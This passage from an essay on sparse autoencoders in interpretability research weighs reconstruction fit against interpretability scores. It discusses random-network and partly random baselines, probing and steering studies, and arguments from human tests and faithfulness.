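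At a fixed number of active latents, the second penalty raised $R^2$ over the plain SAE in all 18 comparisons across the embeddings and image collections, and raised the Monosemanticity Score in 16. But it had a higher $R^2$ and a lower score than the first penalty every time, a pattern similar to that between the correlated topic model and LDA. Many of the differences in $R^2$ are tiny, though, and the tuning favoured the score.

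The same table thus contains two negative relationships and one positive one between reconstruction and interpretability. Whether better reconstruction brings more interpretable latents depends on the method used to improve reconstruction.

### Latents from untrained networks

We might choose a dictionary by its interpretability score if we can't choose it by fit, but a high score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the network learned if a network that has learned nothing also scores high. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such networks score high, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained TopK SAEs on the resulting activations, and scored 100 latents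 per SAE by fuzzing.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The gap was wider for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

A random network can produce readable latents because its input already has structure. Suppose a token's input vector is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is sparse, so that the vector combines a few directions from a dictionary $D$. After multiplication by a random weight matrix $W$, it becomes

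$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse code $\mathbf{z}$ is the same. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks seemed to preserve this structure or even strengthen it. As a control, they gave the network a new random vector each time a token occurred, so the same word no longer had a consistent input. The fuzzing scores then fell almost to chance.

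The latents of trained and random networks did differ in what they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over tokens. The spread increased in the later layers of trained networks, where one would expect more abstract latents, but stayed low in random networks because many of their latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

These were explanation scores, but intruder tests with random intruders probably have the same weakness, since a latent for a single word passes them easily. Such a latent may describe a random network correctly, because the network does carry information about which token it received, but it doesn't describe anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues stressed that SAEs on trained networks may still find learned features, and that the scores don't show whether they have.

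### Partly random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used a trained language model but made the SAE partly random. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another did the same with the encoder's. In a third, the soft-frozen decoder, training could change the decoder's directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

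The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones. With BatchTopK and an L0 of 160, their detection accuracy was 88 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a fully trained SAE and 50 per cent for guessing. With JumpReLU, they explained 79 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for a fully trained SAE.

A soft-frozen decoder is much less random than it sounds, however. With a cosine of 0.8, a direction of length 1 can be written as

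$$\mathbf{w} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the random start and $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to it, which training is free to choose. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A learned component of 0.6 is about 29 times as large. The encoder can also learn freely. High scores for this baseline may therefore mean that an SAE needs only part of each direction to learn something real.

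The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they did worse. They explained only 58 and 60 per cent of the variance. With a frozen encoder, about 30 per cent of latents had an explanation score above 0.7, which is still a considerable share given that their encoder directions were never trained. A frozen decoder also matched the fully trained SAE in one comparison of how well a single latent could identify a concept. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, so a few readable examples are very little evidence, and even an average score needs to be compared with a random baseline.

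The problem extends to image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Only the paper's own scores for matching latents to annotated concepts, and a score called TAPAScore, clearly separated the trained SAEs from both baselines. Its other measures, including the average Monosemanticity Score, did not.

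### Probing and steering

Another way to judge a dictionary is to test it on a practical task such as probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a network's activations, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected SAE latents to help when training data is scarce, because a probe should learn more easily from a few meaningful latents than from thousands of uninterpreted numbers.

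They collected 113 classification tasks and used validation data to choose the best probe for each, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus SAE probes. Under normal conditions, adding SAE probes changed the choice to an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. Adding them also brought no average gain when examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

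The latents' labels were somewhat useful. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with test texts in another language. A language model read the descriptions of the probe's eight latents and ranked one about scientific experiments as the least relevant. Removing low-ranked latents improved the probe's AUROC on this task and one other, by 0.024 and 0.052.

SAEs with a higher L0 worked better for probing, but Karvonen and colleagues often found better interpretability at a lower L0, so the most interpretable dictionary may not be the most useful one. Probing puts SAEs at a disadvantage, though, because an ordinary probe is trained on labelled examples of the property it has to detect. SAEs might be more useful for finding properties that nobody thought to label.

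In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models to study steering, in which a researcher adds a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. A language model judged whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

Kendall's tau between interpretability and steering scores was 0.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs. The relationship was strongest for sparse SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. The figure for each L0 comes from only 15 SAEs, but together they suggest that interpretability is a better guide to steering within the range of sparsity that researchers normally use.

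Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's next-token predictions. Steering improved by about half compared with an earlier selection method, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared. They calculated the correlation using each SAE's improvement from the selection, and an SAE that already steered well may have had less room to improve, so the result doesn't show that interpretable latents steer badly.

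### The case for choosing by human tests

A dictionary is meant to help people understand a network, so one that nobody can interpret fails at its purpose, however low its reconstruction error. On this view, reconstruction error is only a proxy for interpretability, as likelihood was for topic models, and researchers should test whether people can interpret the dictionary.

The clearest support for this view comes from Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on artificial data. They mixed 3,200 known features, a few common and most rare, into 100-dimensional vectors and trained four SAE designs to recover them. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones. Reconstruction fit did not reveal this difference, since all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

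A dictionary can reconstruct its inputs perfectly and still be useless, as in the one-hot case. Karvonen and colleagues give the equivalent for SAEs, an infinitely wide dictionary with one latent active at a time. Feature absorption is a more realistic case in which the objective rewards the wrong result. SAEs with nearly the same fit can also differ in coherence, as Jacquier and colleagues' do, so choosing the more coherent one may not make reconstruction worse.

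This supports judging dictionaries by more than fit, but it doesn't establish that human tests would pick the best one. The artificial features have no meaning for a person to recognise, so an intruder test could not have shown that TopK did best. On real networks, people might also prefer a dictionary full of single-word latents, which are easy to recognise but also occur in random networks.

### The case from faithfulness

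The opposing argument is that an SAE is meant to show what is happening inside a particular network. If a latent is easy to read but the network doesn't use it, the reader learns something false about the network. This may be worse than an error that is hard to read, because people will believe it.

A latent that raters don't recognise may still be correct. A network learns whatever helps it predict text, and some of that may have no name or may mean nothing to the raters, just as some topics make sense only to insiders. If researchers choose dictionaries by what raters recognise, they will tend to remove such latents first. They would then be least likely to discover what they didn't already expect, which may be the most important reason to look inside a network.

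Faithfulness doesn't justify choosing a dictionary by reconstruction error alone, though. A good reconstruction shows that the active latents together contain most of the information in the activations, but not that the network uses each latent as a separate unit. Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30 per cent of latents recur when the same SAE is retrained from a different random seed. If two such dictionaries reconstruct equally well, we can't tell from reconstruction error which of their latents the network uses.

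RAVEL, one of the measures in SAEBench, tests latents by changing them and observing the network. Researchers replace some of the latents active on "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". If the latents separate facts, the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. In Korznikov and colleagues' study, fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 on this test. SAEs with frozen decoders, whose directions are completely random, scored 0.57 to 0.62, while those with soft-frozen decoders, whose directions are partly random, scored up to 0.78. The test therefore distinguishes trained directions from completely random ones, but not from partly random ones.

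The two positions differ most over Klindt and colleagues' assumption that true features are easier to understand than mixtures of them. If the assumption holds, a failed intruder test is evidence that a latent is wrong. But if some true features are no easier to understand than mixtures, the test rejects correct latents along with bad ones. The base64 latent whose pattern appeared only in the decoded strings is a small example of a correct latent being rejected. Raters might have passed it if they had seen the decoded text beside each passage.
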